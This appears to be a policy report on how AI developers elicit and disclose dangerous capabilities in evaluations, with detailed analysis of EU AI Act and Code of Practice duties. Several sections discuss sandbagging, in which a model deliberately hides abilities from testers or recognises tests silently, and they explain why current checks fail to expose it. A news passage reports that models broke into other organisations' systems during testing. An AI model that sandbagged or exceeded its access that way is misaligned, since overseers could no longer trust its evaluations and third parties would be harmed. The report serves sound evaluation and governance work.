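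The test in this entry is also small, at forty exercises, which is a problem that has little to do with elicitation. If the exercises are a random sample of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval around 14 out of 40 runs from about 22% to 50%. The upper end is roughly at the danger threshold of 50%, so a careful reader would be less confident in the developer's claim that the result is "below the threshold".

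### Why a full list can still describe a weak test

Suppose two developers publish this entry word for word. At developer A, the engineers ran out of ideas after four weeks, and nothing they tried in the fifth made any difference. At developer B, the score was still climbing at release. Both lists of methods are complete and accurate, and both would do well on STREAM. But a reader can't judge from either list whether the effort was sufficient, because that depends on what more effort would have achieved, and the lists cover only what the testers did.

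Scores at several levels of effort would help. Suppose both developers also publish how many exercises their models had solved under lower token limits:

| Token limit per attempt | Developer A: exercises solved | Developer B: exercises solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 million | 12 | 2 |
| 5 million | 14 | 8 |
| 20 million | 14 | 14 |

Both models have a headline score of 14. Developer A's model gained nothing from the last fourfold increase in the token limit, while developer B's solved six more exercises with each fourfold increase. If that continued, a limit of 80 million tokens would bring developer B's model to 20, the danger threshold. Only developer A therefore has much reason to say that its model is below the threshold.

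Figures like these take little extra work to produce. The logs of the long runs already record how many tokens the model had used when it solved each exercise, so testers can fill in most of the table without running anything again. (The result is only approximate if the model is told its token limit, because it might use fewer tokens under a tighter one.) A developer could do the same for staff time by publishing the best score reached by the end of each week. Scores that are still rising when testing ends are a clear sign that the testers stopped too early, though a plateau doesn't prove that the model can do no better.

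If a report includes a score with a public scaffold, outsiders can run the same scaffold on other models, or on the same model once it is available, and check whether they get similar results. Comparing that score with the custom one also shows how much the developer's own work added. In the invented entry, custom scaffolding and fine-tuning together raised the score from 11 to 14. If the custom setup had scored lower than the public one, a reader would suspect a fault in the custom setup. If the scores had been the same, the reader would have to decide whether the public agent was already good enough or the engineers had achieved nothing in five weeks, and the list of failed ideas would help with that.

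Readers also need to know why the model failed. *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends that developers read transcripts to find out how common spurious failures are, and then fix them. Publishing the count would let readers work out how much any remaining ones could change the score. In the invented test, the model failed all ten attempts at 26 exercises. Suppose the testers read those 260 transcripts and find spurious failures, such as a crashed tool, in three of the exercises. Even if the model had solved all three, it would have scored 17, which is below the threshold of 20. If the faults had affected seven exercises, the score could have been 21, and the developer shouldn't claim a result below the threshold until it has fixed the faults and run those exercises again.

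Reading 260 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long, takes a lot of work. The International Network suggests using language models to scan for particular kinds of failure, as long as people check a representative sample of the results. A developer also has some freedom in deciding which failures are spurious, and an incentive to call a failure real. A few examples of both spurious and real failures would let readers see how the developer told them apart.

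Replication by outsiders is the strongest of these checks and the rarest. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-test pairs in their collection each had results from only one party. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of those differences probably come from different elicitation rather than mistakes, but it is hard to tell which without the settings.

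An outside team that follows the developer's procedure exactly can catch errors, but it will also reproduce any under-elicitation. To find out whether the effort was sufficient, the team needs the freedom and access to try for a higher score. *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends giving outside evaluators at least a helpful-only model without filters, ideally with good fine-tuning, and letting them publish what they find. If such a team reached 19 on the invented test after two weeks, readers would know that the original 14 was a poor estimate. The developer's claim would be much stronger if the team made a serious attempt and also reached only 14.

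### What sandbagging leaves unresolved

These additions are good at exposing testers who did too little, but they work much less well if the model is deliberately underperforming. If a model consistently hid an ability, its score would stay flat as the token limit rose and would be about the same with either scaffold. Its failures could look real in the transcripts. An outside team using similar methods would probably get the same score, which would make the result look more reliable than it is.

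The fine-tuning details are the most informative part of this entry. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested ways to recover hidden abilities from password-locked models and from models trained with a new method that made the abilities harder to recover. Prompting recovered the abilities on multiple-choice questions, but steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the abilities hidden by the new method. Hacking is closer to programming than to multiple choice, so a hacking report that describes dozens of prompts but no fine-tuning is weak evidence that the model wasn't sandbagging.

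Readers also need to know where the fine-tuning data came from and how much of it there was, because "We fine-tuned the model" could describe a strong check on sandbagging or almost no check. In the invented entry, the developer trained the model on its own successful solutions. That may make the model more consistent, but if it was holding back on difficult exercises, the training data would lack solutions to them. Solutions written by human experts would avoid this problem, though Redwood Research points out that a model may need more examples than the testers have.

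A developer that checks its procedure on a password-locked model should also publish how much of the hidden ability the procedure recovered. If it recovered only half, readers would have good reason to distrust the main result. Full recovery would be somewhat reassuring, but less than it seems, because such models are so artificial.

The International Network asks evaluators to report any case where a model remarks that it is being tested, and to discuss how this might have affected the results. Such remarks are a useful warning sign, but readers can infer much less from their absence, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers don't yet have a reliable way to measure how often that happens.

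No entry in a report can currently establish whether a model deliberately underperformed, which gives Barnett and Thiergart's proposal an advantage over a checklist. The invented developer would have to state that it assumes the model did not, and then either defend the assumption or admit that it can't. If it admitted that, the result of 14 out of 40 would still be evidence of what people could get the model to do with similar effort, but the developer couldn't cite it as evidence that the model would be safe acting on its own.

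## What must providers tell the EU AI Office about elicitation?

EU law requires developers of the most capable models to document how they evaluate them, but neither of the provisions that set out this duty contains the word "elicitation". The voluntary Code supplies most of the missing detail. Developers that sign it must tell the AI Office how they elicited the model, although the Code doesn't specify how much detail they must give.

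### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act calls these developers "providers". Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes with the most advanced abilities and could harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. According to *GPAI models*, a compliance guide, the Act presumes systemic risk in any model that took more than 10^25 computing operations to train. The threshold in California's SB 53 is ten times higher.

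The EU AI Act's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) requires these providers to evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

Section 2 of the EU AI Act's *Annex XI* applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires the documentation to give a "detailed description of the evaluation strategies", including the results, criteria, metrics and the method for identifying limitations. Where applicable, providers must also describe their adversarial testing, any adaptations of the model such as alignment and fine-tuning, and how the software components fit together.

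Some of these terms are also used in elicitation, but here they probably describe the product itself. Fine-tuning appears beside alignment as a "model adaptation", which most naturally means the training that shaped the product rather than extra training that testers give a copy of the model to raise its score. The software components are probably also part of the product, not test scaffolding.

The invented developer that gave its model one attempt at each of forty hacking exercises, with no tools, could document the strategy (forty exercises), the criterion (solved or not), the metric (the number solved) and the result (three). The AI Office could object that a description is not "detailed" if it omits the number of attempts and whether the model had tools, and that such a weak test does not reflect the state of the art. Both objections look strong, but the developer could answer that no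 provision required it to report either detail.

This documentation also stays with the provider by default. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, providers must keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. So under Annex XI alone, the AI Office might not see the description of a weak test unless it asked.

### Who has to follow the Code

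Independent experts wrote the Code for the European Commission. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) gives providers a way to show that they meet their obligations under the Act. The Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool, and the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The signatories include Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the Commission's list as quoted by AI for Less Suffering. xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter, the one that covers elicitation. Meta declined to sign, citing possible harm to AI innovation in Europe, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

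A provider that doesn't sign the Code of Practice still has to obey the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says such a provider may show compliance by other appropriate methods, but Taylor Wessing notes that it must show the Commission that those methods are adequate. Meta, which hasn't signed, therefore can't skip evaluations, but it hasn't committed to sending the AI Office a Model Report or to describing its elicitation in the Code's terms.

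Signing the Code may make less practical difference than that suggests. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. If so, a non-signatory would need something equivalent to the Code's rules on elicitation. This is one practitioner's reading of the AI Office's questions, but it fits the view of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the chapter containing those rules may become a minimum standard of practice.

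### The required level of elicitation

Appendix 3.2 of the Code commits signatories to "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Samwald and colleagues define elicitation as technical work that systematically enhances a model's abilities so that testers can accurately measure the full range that "can likely be attained". This definition is demanding because it covers what someone could probably get out of the model, not just what the testers got.

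The elicitation techniques must minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of the model deceiving its testers, for example by sandbagging. Examples in Appendix 3.2 include adapting test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding and tools, as well as fine-tuning and prompt engineering.

None of these techniques is strictly compulsory. The Code introduces them with "such as" rather than "including", which its glossary defines as marking a required minimum. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) also treats them as examples. A signatory could therefore leave out fine-tuning if it could show that its other techniques were state of the art. That would be hard to show for sandbagging, since only fine-tuning recovered the best-hidden abilities on the programming task in *The Elicitation Game*.

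Appendix 3.2 sets two minimum levels of elicitation. One requires signatories to "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the relevant risk scenario. This is close to Redwood Research's idea of human-bounding elicitation, in which testers stand in for attackers.

The amount of elicitation required depends on the attacker in the scenario, and the signatory writes its own scenarios. Measure 2.2 requires only that they be "appropriate" in number and level of detail. A developer whose scenario involves a lone amateur can stop elicitation much earlier than one whose scenario involves a criminal group, even if their models are identical.

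The Code's rules on protecting models from theft describe one group of attackers in numbers, as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. Signatories don't have to use this group as the attacker in their hacking evaluations. If they did, ten people working full-time for three months would have about 5,000 hours, compared with 600 in the invented entry, though they would spend only some of that time on elicitation. Computing would use little of their budget. At the UK AI Security Institute's average of about $10 for a run with a limit of 50 million tokens, ten attempts at each of forty exercises would cost about $4,000.

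The other minimum is to match how people are expected to use the model, with equivalent scaffolding and tools. This covers products the signatory plans or is considering, as well as known uses of similar models if the signatory can't rule out the same uses of its own. A developer that sells its models inside a sophisticated coding product couldn't test a new one only in a basic loop. If the product's scaffolding helped as much as Claude Code helped Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, the difference could easily take a model across a danger threshold.

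The two minimum requirements, matching the skills of potential attackers and giving the model its usual scaffolding, don't help much with sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Loss of control is one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, and it need not involve a human attacker whose skills testers could match. A model can also hold back when it has its usual scaffolding. That leaves the general duty to minimise the risk of deception with state-of-the-art techniques, but none of these can currently show that a model did its best.

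### How definite is "state of the art"?

Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is whatever providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and reduce those risks at a given time. The standard therefore depends partly on the practices of a small group of companies. The definition doesn't specify how far beyond best practice the state of the art is, and it includes no token limit, number of attempts or hours of work.

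The Code's drafters deliberately chose reporting requirements over fixed numerical targets. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had no key performance indicators and "instead sharpened the reporting Commitments". Fixed targets would have become outdated quickly, but without them the disclosure matters more, because the AI Office has no figure in the Code to check a test against.

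A hacking evaluation with one attempt and no tools still falls short of the requirement on any sensible reading. So does an evaluation limited to 2.5 million tokens when it is used to claim that a model is below a danger threshold, because the UK AI Security Institute states that testing with this limit understates what models can do.

A limit of 20 million tokens is harder to judge. The institute has published runs at 50 million, and most models in one of its simulated attacks were still improving at 100 million. The definition expressly refers to research and puts the state of the art beyond what competitors accept, so it would be a weak defence for a provider to say that these are research experiments and that its competitors don't go so far. But the same reasoning could require 100 million tokens, or 500 million, and the definition doesn't give a stopping point. It would be sensible to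 stop when more tokens no longer change the conclusion about risk, but a provider would have to argue for that itself.

The definition also doesn't distinguish between developers that have a private method and those that don't. If one developer builds a much better hacking scaffold and keeps it private, the scaffold may well be at the forefront of technology, but competitors can't copy it. It would be reasonable to hold that developer to its own best methods and everyone else to published ones.

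The Code's introductory recitals also allow for a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. This could spare the provider of a plainly weak model from expensive elicitation. It offers little to the provider of a highly capable model, because a low score from a weak test doesn't conclusively rule out systemic risk.

The provider first decides what counts as state of the art. Under Measure 10.1, it must keep track of why it chose a particular method and be ready to show this justification to the AI Office. The AI Office can disagree, and signatories accept that they must interpret the Code in line with any guidance it issues. The AI Office also chairs a Signatory Taskforce, which is meant to make the application of the Code consistent. If a provider contested a fine, the EU's courts would make the final decision.

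The AI Office may rarely be able to look closely. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the new enforcement team had 38 people. They are supported by a scientific panel and by Lead Scientific Adviser Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist whose role covers model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. They would have to judge elicitation in biology, hacking, manipulation and loss of control for every large developer, while the methods keep changing. In most cases the provider's own judgement will probably stand unless something in its report looks wrong.

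### What the Model Report must contain

Measure 7.3 lists the evidence that a signatory must put in its Model Report, and four of its items bear on elicitation.

The most direct requirement is in point (1)(e). The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and describe how the signatory ran and scored the tests and "how the model was elicited". It must also compare scores across model versions and evaluation settings.

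Because of the word "all", a developer that scored 3 out of 40 in its first week and 14 a month later couldn't report only the 3, since the higher score is plainly relevant to the risk. If a developer ran its test at three token limits, the comparison across settings should let the AI Office see whether the score was still rising. But the Code doesn't clearly require anyone to test at several limits, because repeating a test under varied conditions is only one of many examples it gives of how to show that a result is sound. It also doesn't make clear whether a signatory must describe the elicitation separately for each test.

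Point (1)(d) requires a comparison between the risks with safeguards in place and the risks "with the model fully elicited". This should stop a signatory from presenting refusals, like those behind gpt-oss's score of zero, as inability. But the requirement is imprecise, because it compares risks rather than scores, and Measure 3.4 lets signatories express risks in words such as "moderate" or "critical". A report could therefore rate the risk as moderate without safeguards and low with them, and leave the AI Office to work out which test results support each rating.

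Under point (1)(f), the report must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For a hacking test, these could be full records of the model's attempts. Signatories must add any attempts that materially affect the understanding of a risk, and a larger random sample if the AI Office asks for one.

Five sample transcripts are enough to reveal a weakness that affected the whole test. If the model had no command line, or if a token limit cut off every attempt, almost any transcript would show it, even if the written description left it out. Occasional faults are easier to miss. If a crashed tool ruined 10% of the 400 attempts in the invented test, the chance that at least one of five random transcripts would show the fault is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. With thirty transcripts, the chance is about 96%, so the power to ask for more is worth using whenever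 a score is close to a threshold.

Point (1)(g) covers the access and other resources that the signatory gave its own testers and any independent evaluators. Independent evaluators may instead report this information directly to the AI Office, which makes it harder for the signatory to exaggerate what it provided.

Appendix 3.4 explains which resources testers should have:

- Access should include, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards (such as a helpful-only model), its written reasoning and data on its internal activity.
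- Testers should have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the evaluations. The Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.
- Computing budgets should allow for long runs, parallel runs and repeats.
- There should be enough staff, and enough engineering support to find and fix software bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is.

The last item in effect requires providers to fund the repair of what METR calls spurious failures. The 20 days cover the whole evaluation, so they leave less time for elicitation than they seem to. The invented team's five weeks of elicitation alone come to 25 business days.

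The description in point (g) is also limited because it concerns what the testers received, which may differ from what they used on a given test. For example, an evaluation team could have a large computing budget and still stop each hacking attempt at 2 million tokens.

The table shows how far these provisions cover the eight components of elicitation effort.

| Component | Where it appears in the Code | Disclosure in the Model Report |
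|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Example in Appendix 3.2 | Implied by "how the model was elicited" |
| Scaffolding | Example in Appendix 3.2, and part of matching expected use | Implied in the same way |
| Tools | Example in Appendix 3.2, and part of matching expected use | Implied in the same way |
| Fine-tuning | Example in Appendix 3.2 | Implied in the same way |
| Sampling budget | Not named, though Appendix 3.4 mentions budgets for repeats | Implied by how the signatory ran and scored the test |
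| Test-time compute | Example in Appendix 3.2 | Implied for each attempt; testers' overall computing budget covered by the resources item |
| Model version | Measure 7.3 and Appendix 3.4 | Explicit: scores across versions, and the access testers had |
| Staff time | Appendix 3.4 | Covered by the resources item, but not for each test |

A signatory that wrote only that it "used custom scaffolding and fine-tuning" would literally have described how it elicited the model. But under the recitals, the level of detail should be proportionate to the risk, and signatories should interpret the Code in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing risk. One sentence could hardly serve that purpose for a model near a danger threshold. The Code has no list of minimum items like the one in STREAM, so a provider and the AI Office could still disagree in good faith about whether a token limit belongs in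 the report.

### Safety margins and records on request

The Code also requires signatories to allow for the possibility that their elicitation fell short. Under Measure 4.1, they decide whether a risk is acceptable by comparing it with their own criteria, with a safety margin that must account for uncertainties in the assessment. Samwald and colleagues give under-elicitation as an example of such an uncertainty. Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification for accepting the risk, including details of the margin.

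This could be more informative than the description of methods, because the signatory has to connect its elicitation to its conclusion. Developers A and B from the earlier example both had a margin of six exercises. Developer A's margin looks comfortable, at least against attackers who use more tokens, because its score had stopped rising. A limit of 80 million tokens could eliminate developer B's margin, and would cost roughly $16 per attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's prices. Developer B could hardly call its margin "appropriate", which is the Code's only requirement for the margin's size.

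The Model Report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and Measure 7.6 requires an update when a change materially undermines that justification. Such changes include more test-time compute, access to additional tools, further training and a material improvement in evaluation methods. If a new public scaffold raised the invented model's score from 14 to 19 three months after release, the signatory should revise its report. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a more capable model will replace the current one within a month.

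If a Model Report is vague, the AI Office can ask for more information. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including results and strategies, for at least ten years after release. They must also be able to account for the key decisions in their risk assessment. Under the Code, evaluations should also be reproducible, and one suggested way to show this is to securely give the AI Office the test data, code and elicitation techniques. This would be far better than a written description because the AI Office could rerun the test and change the settings, but signatories may choose another way to show reproducibility.

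### Where the requirements are weaker

The full elicitation standard applies before a model's release and again when its Model Report needs updating. During development and after release, signatories also run "lighter-touch" evaluations at points they choose themselves, for example after a certain amount of training. Measure 1.2 exempts these evaluations from all of Appendix 3.

Frequent, lighter-touch tests are sensible, since nobody could spend five weeks on elicitation at every stage of training. But signatories use the results to help decide whether to look more closely. If a lighter-touch test under-elicits a model used inside the company, a dangerous ability could go unnoticed for months before the full assessment. Barnett and Thiergart raise the same problem about tests for early warning signs.

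The Code also requires less of signatories when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or minor differences. The signatory must also know of no difference between the two models that would materially increase the risk, and foresee no materially different scenario. If the model qualifies, the signatory doesn't have to use independent external evaluators before release or give outside evaluators free access to the model afterwards.

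The benchmarks must meet the Code's evaluation standard, which includes state-of-the-art elicitation, so a signatory can't legitimately qualify by testing the new model badly. But an easy benchmark, such as the virology test on which OpenAI's o3 looked no better than o1, could still mislead the signatory.

The reference model's apparent safety may also depend on old tests with weak elicitation. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment, as long as the signatory knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This problem will probably matter most for smaller, cheaper models, because a company's new flagship is likely to beat its predecessors on the benchmarks.

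Small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may give less detail in their Model Reports where their size and capacity make it necessary. They must still meet the elicitation requirements in Appendix 3.2. A drawback is that the AI Office may receive the shortest descriptions from the companies with the fewest people to do the work. Writing down a token limit and the number of attempts takes any company a few minutes, so size hardly seems to justify leaving them out.

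Timing is a larger weakness. Measure 7.7 allows signatories to provide the Model Report as late as the moment of release, so the AI Office may have no time to read about the elicitation before the public can use the model.

A signatory can also deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, it must send an interim report with its justification for accepting the risks, including the safety margins, and information about wider changes in the risk landscape. The interim report can leave out everything in Measure 7.3, which covers the test results, the description of elicitation, the samples and the testers' resources. Until the full report arrives, the AI Office may know that a developer considers its model safe, and by what margin, without being able to check how hard anyone tested it.

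The delay matters most if the developer has published the weights, because three weeks is more than enough time for people to copy them.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on providers have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The AI Office can now request technical documentation, run its own evaluations and demand corrective steps, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

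The power to run evaluations matters most for elicitation. With enough access, the AI Office could give developer B's model 80 million tokens per attempt and see whether it reached the danger threshold, however little detail the developer had given about its own testing. The Commission adopted detailed rules for such evaluations on July 20, 2026. *European legal update* (Patašiūtė, Prakapavičius and Tihomirova, 2026) reports that they cover access through programming interfaces, source code and other technical means, and the appointment of independent experts. The rules took effect on August 10, according to the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They concern procedure, and PPC Land noted that the draft created no new substantive obligations, so it did not make "state of the art" any more definite.

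Because the Code is voluntary, a fine would presumably have to rest on a breach of the Act. If a report left out a token limit, the AI Office could not rely on Appendix 3.2 alone. It would have to argue that the evaluation fell short of the state of the art required by Article 55, or that the documentation lacked the detail required by Annex XI. The Code would be useful evidence on both points, especially against a company that had signed it.

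On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, Mätzler reports. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not specify which companies had received them (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The questions on Article 55 could well cover elicitation, since that article contains the duty to evaluate.

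The AI Office sent more pointed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests in the summer. In October, Virkkunen said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. External evaluation is the closest of these to elicitation, because the Code requires signatories to give outside testers adequate access, time and computing. The AI Office reportedly sent the requests because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, which at least suggests it is willing to reject an inadequate account.

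*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that formal investigations of both companies could open in December 2026 or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Legal experts doubt that the Act applies, because the break-ins happened during testing and the Act exempts research. Bloomberg's sources countered that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

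How broadly the research exemption is read could affect what providers have to disclose about models they don't release. The deadline for a Model Report depends on placing the model on the market, so a company that uses a powerful model only internally may never have to send one. A broad reading of the exemption would also make it harder for the AI Office to ask how the company had tested that model. On either reading, the company would have to document its evaluations once it put the model on the market.

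## How much of the EU disclosure reaches the public?

The AI Office receives a signatory's full Model Report, which describes how the signatory elicited the model. The public may get only a summary, and the Code doesn't clearly require that summary to mention elicitation. An earlier draft came closer to requiring it.

### What signatories have to publish

Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, signatories publish a "summarised version" of their Model Reports and frameworks, and of any updates, "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". This condition governs both whether a signatory has to publish anything and how much.

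A signatory releasing a new flagship model probably has to publish something. It could argue that publication is never necessary because the AI Office has the full report and can assess the risk itself, but the AI Office gets a full report on every model a signatory releases, so the duty to publish would then never apply. Samwald and colleagues also exempt models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which would be pointless if publication weren't normally necessary for the others. A signatory doesn't have to publish anything about a smaller, cheaper model that qualifies for this exemption.

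Signatories may remove information from the summary to avoid undermining their safeguards or to protect sensitive commercial information. The first reason would justify withholding a prompt that reliably gets around a model's refusals. A company could plausibly use the second to withhold the design of a private scaffold, and the Code doesn't require signatories to weigh their commercial interest against the public's. Withholding the token limit or the number of attempts would be harder to justify, because these details give little help to attackers or competitors.

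These grounds for removal matter only if the details would otherwise belong in the summary. The summary need only contain "high-level descriptions" of the risk assessment results and of the safety and security mitigations. Measure 10.2 also sets no deadline, so the summary could appear weeks after the model.

### A summary that leaves out elicitation

Suppose the invented developer with forty hacking exercises has signed the Code. It could publish this summary:

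> We assessed the model for all four risks specified in the Code. In our tests for cyberattacks, it scored below our danger threshold. We rate that risk as moderate without safeguards and low with them. We train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and encrypt its weights.

This summary appears to meet the minimum, since it describes results, safety mitigations and security mitigations. But the developer could truthfully publish the same words whether it had spent 600 hours on skilled elicitation or had given the model one attempt per exercise and no tools. The second approach would break its commitment to state-of-the-art elicitation, and readers of the summary could not tell which approach it had used.

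The published summary of the company's framework may describe the usual approach to elicitation, but readers still wouldn't learn what the testers did in a particular test.

There is a good argument that the Code requires more than this. Signatories must publish whatever is necessary to assess the risk, and outsiders can't assess it from a low score unless they know how hard the testers tried to elicit the capability. The Code's glossary supports this reading, because it treats whatever follows "including", or a grammatical variation such as "will include", as a minimum that is also "indicative of further items". The recitals on purpose and proportionality support it too. On this reading, a summary for a model near a danger threshold should give at least the token limit, the number of attempts and the tools.

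The main difficulty is that Measure 10.2 doesn't specify who needs to assess the risk. If only the company and the AI Office do, the public doesn't need the elicitation details. If outsiders do, it is hard to say how much detail is enough. Knowing how many hours testers spent and reading the full transcripts would help outsiders assess the risk better, but a document containing all of that would hardly be a summary. A signatory could also point out that the Code expressly requires the full Model Report to describe "how the model was elicited" but doesn't list this in the minimum content for the public version.

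The broader reading better fits the purpose of publishing a summary, but the AI Office would probably struggle to fault a signatory that followed the narrower one. The Office could settle which reading applies by issuing guidance.

### How the duty to publish became narrower

The drafters narrowed the duty to publish twice in about seven months. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) assumed that a redacted version of each Model Report would be public. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) required publication only where necessary to assess and mitigate risk. The final Code kept that condition and reduced what the published document must cover.

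| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When signatories publish | For each Model Report | Where necessary to assess and mitigate risk | Where necessary to assess or mitigate risk |
| What they publish | The Model Report with redactions, or an equivalent | The Model Report, or a summary with the methodology, results, reasons for release and mitigations | A summary with high-level descriptions of results and mitigations |
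| When they can withhold sensitive commercial information | If the harm is disproportionate to any benefit to society | If the harm is disproportionate to the benefit to society | Whenever protecting it requires removal |

The loss of the methodology matters most for elicitation. Under the third draft, a summary would have described how the company assessed the risk, "including details to establish rigour". The drafters' notes on rigour gave appropriate elicitation as one way to show that a result holds outside the test, and also mentioned disclosing the settings of the test environment. A company could still have disputed whether "details" included a token limit, but it would have found a summary with nothing on elicitation much harder to defend.

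The third draft also tied publication to purposes that clearly involve outsiders, such as public awareness of a model's risks and society's resilience against them. A firm that runs hospital networks, for example, might want to know whether a new model can break into its systems. The final text omits these purposes, which makes it easier to argue that only the AI Office needs the details.

The requirements for elicitation itself changed less. The third draft asked signatories to elicit the "upper limit" of a model's current and reasonably foreseeable abilities, which is somewhat more demanding than the final Code's range of abilities that "can likely be attained". But the final Code requires evaluators to at least match the relevant attackers' skills, whereas the third draft stressed "realistic" skills and noted that some attackers might be unable to elicit a model fully.

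The second draft had a performance indicator based on the engineering hours spent on elicitation. The drafters removed it because it seemed inappropriate for the size and structure of many providers and "would not be sufficient either". Hours alone can't show that a test was good, but the figure is still useful, and the drafters could have kept it as something to report without setting a target.

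### What the drafters, companies and critics said

The drafters acknowledged that publishing redacted reports was already common industry practice. They said they added the condition in the third draft "to better align with the AI Act". Their explanation has some basis, because the Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training content but has no similar requirement for safety evaluations. The final Code has no notes on changes, so it gives no reason for dropping the methodology.

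A group of model providers had made the same legal argument in the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, writing that parts of the public transparency commitment fell outside the Act. They wrote that these parts also raised confidentiality and security concerns, and they wanted the drafters to remove anything without a tangible safety benefit. According to the European Commission, the drafters received 336 submissions on the second draft, so this paper may not have been what persuaded them.

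The same companies also wanted to limit what they documented for regulators. They thought descriptions of tests and results were likely to contain trade secrets, and suggested replacing them with "a general statement explaining any testing carried out on the model". If the drafters had agreed, even the AI Office might have been unable to tell from the documentation that a test was weak.

The third draft seems to have eased some of the industry's worries about publication. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a later industry submission, objects at length to mandatory external testing but does not ask to change the duty to publish Model Reports. The drafters nevertheless narrowed that duty further.

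Critics thought the third draft had already weakened public disclosure too much. *EU AI Act* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, called for "a stronger commitment to public disclosure" and objected that providers would share information about specific evaluations only with authorities. It focused mainly on what other developers need to know to build on a model safely. Communia (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, similarly objected that the draft no longer committed providers to publishing a summary of their copyright policy and only encouraged it. Neither singled out the new condition on publishing Model Reports.

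### Could a journalist get the full report?

Signatories give the AI Office their Model Reports without redactions, apart from any that national security laws require. Under the Code, the AI Office must handle this information as Article 78 of the AI Act requires. A note in the European Commission's third draft explains that Article 78 obliges those who receive information to keep it confidential, particularly intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. They must also protect it with adequate cybersecurity.

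Article 78 restricts the authorities, but it doesn't stop a company from publishing its own report. Under the Code, a company can deliver its Model Report to the AI Office through a publicly accessible link.

If a company publishes only a summary, a journalist or researcher can ask the Commission for the full report under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's access-to-documents law. It gives EU citizens and residents a right of access to documents held by the EU institutions, including those sent by companies. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so this right covers the Model Reports it holds.

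The exceptions in Article 4 of the regulation fit a Model Report fairly well. The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security, an exception that could cover instructions for getting a model to help with a weapon. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest.

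If an exception applies to only part of a document, the Commission has to release the rest. A narrow request therefore has a better chance than a request for the whole report. Someone could ask only for the token limit, the number of attempts and the hours spent on elicitation in the hacking tests. The company would find it hard to explain how a competitor could exploit knowing that each attempt was limited to 20 million tokens. But the Commission can release only what it has, and the Code doesn't expressly require a Model Report to give the token limit.

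The Commission might also try to avoid examining the report line by line. The EU's courts allow it to presume that whole categories of documents, such as its merger and cartel files, are confidential. It could argue for a similar presumption for Model Reports, citing Article 78.

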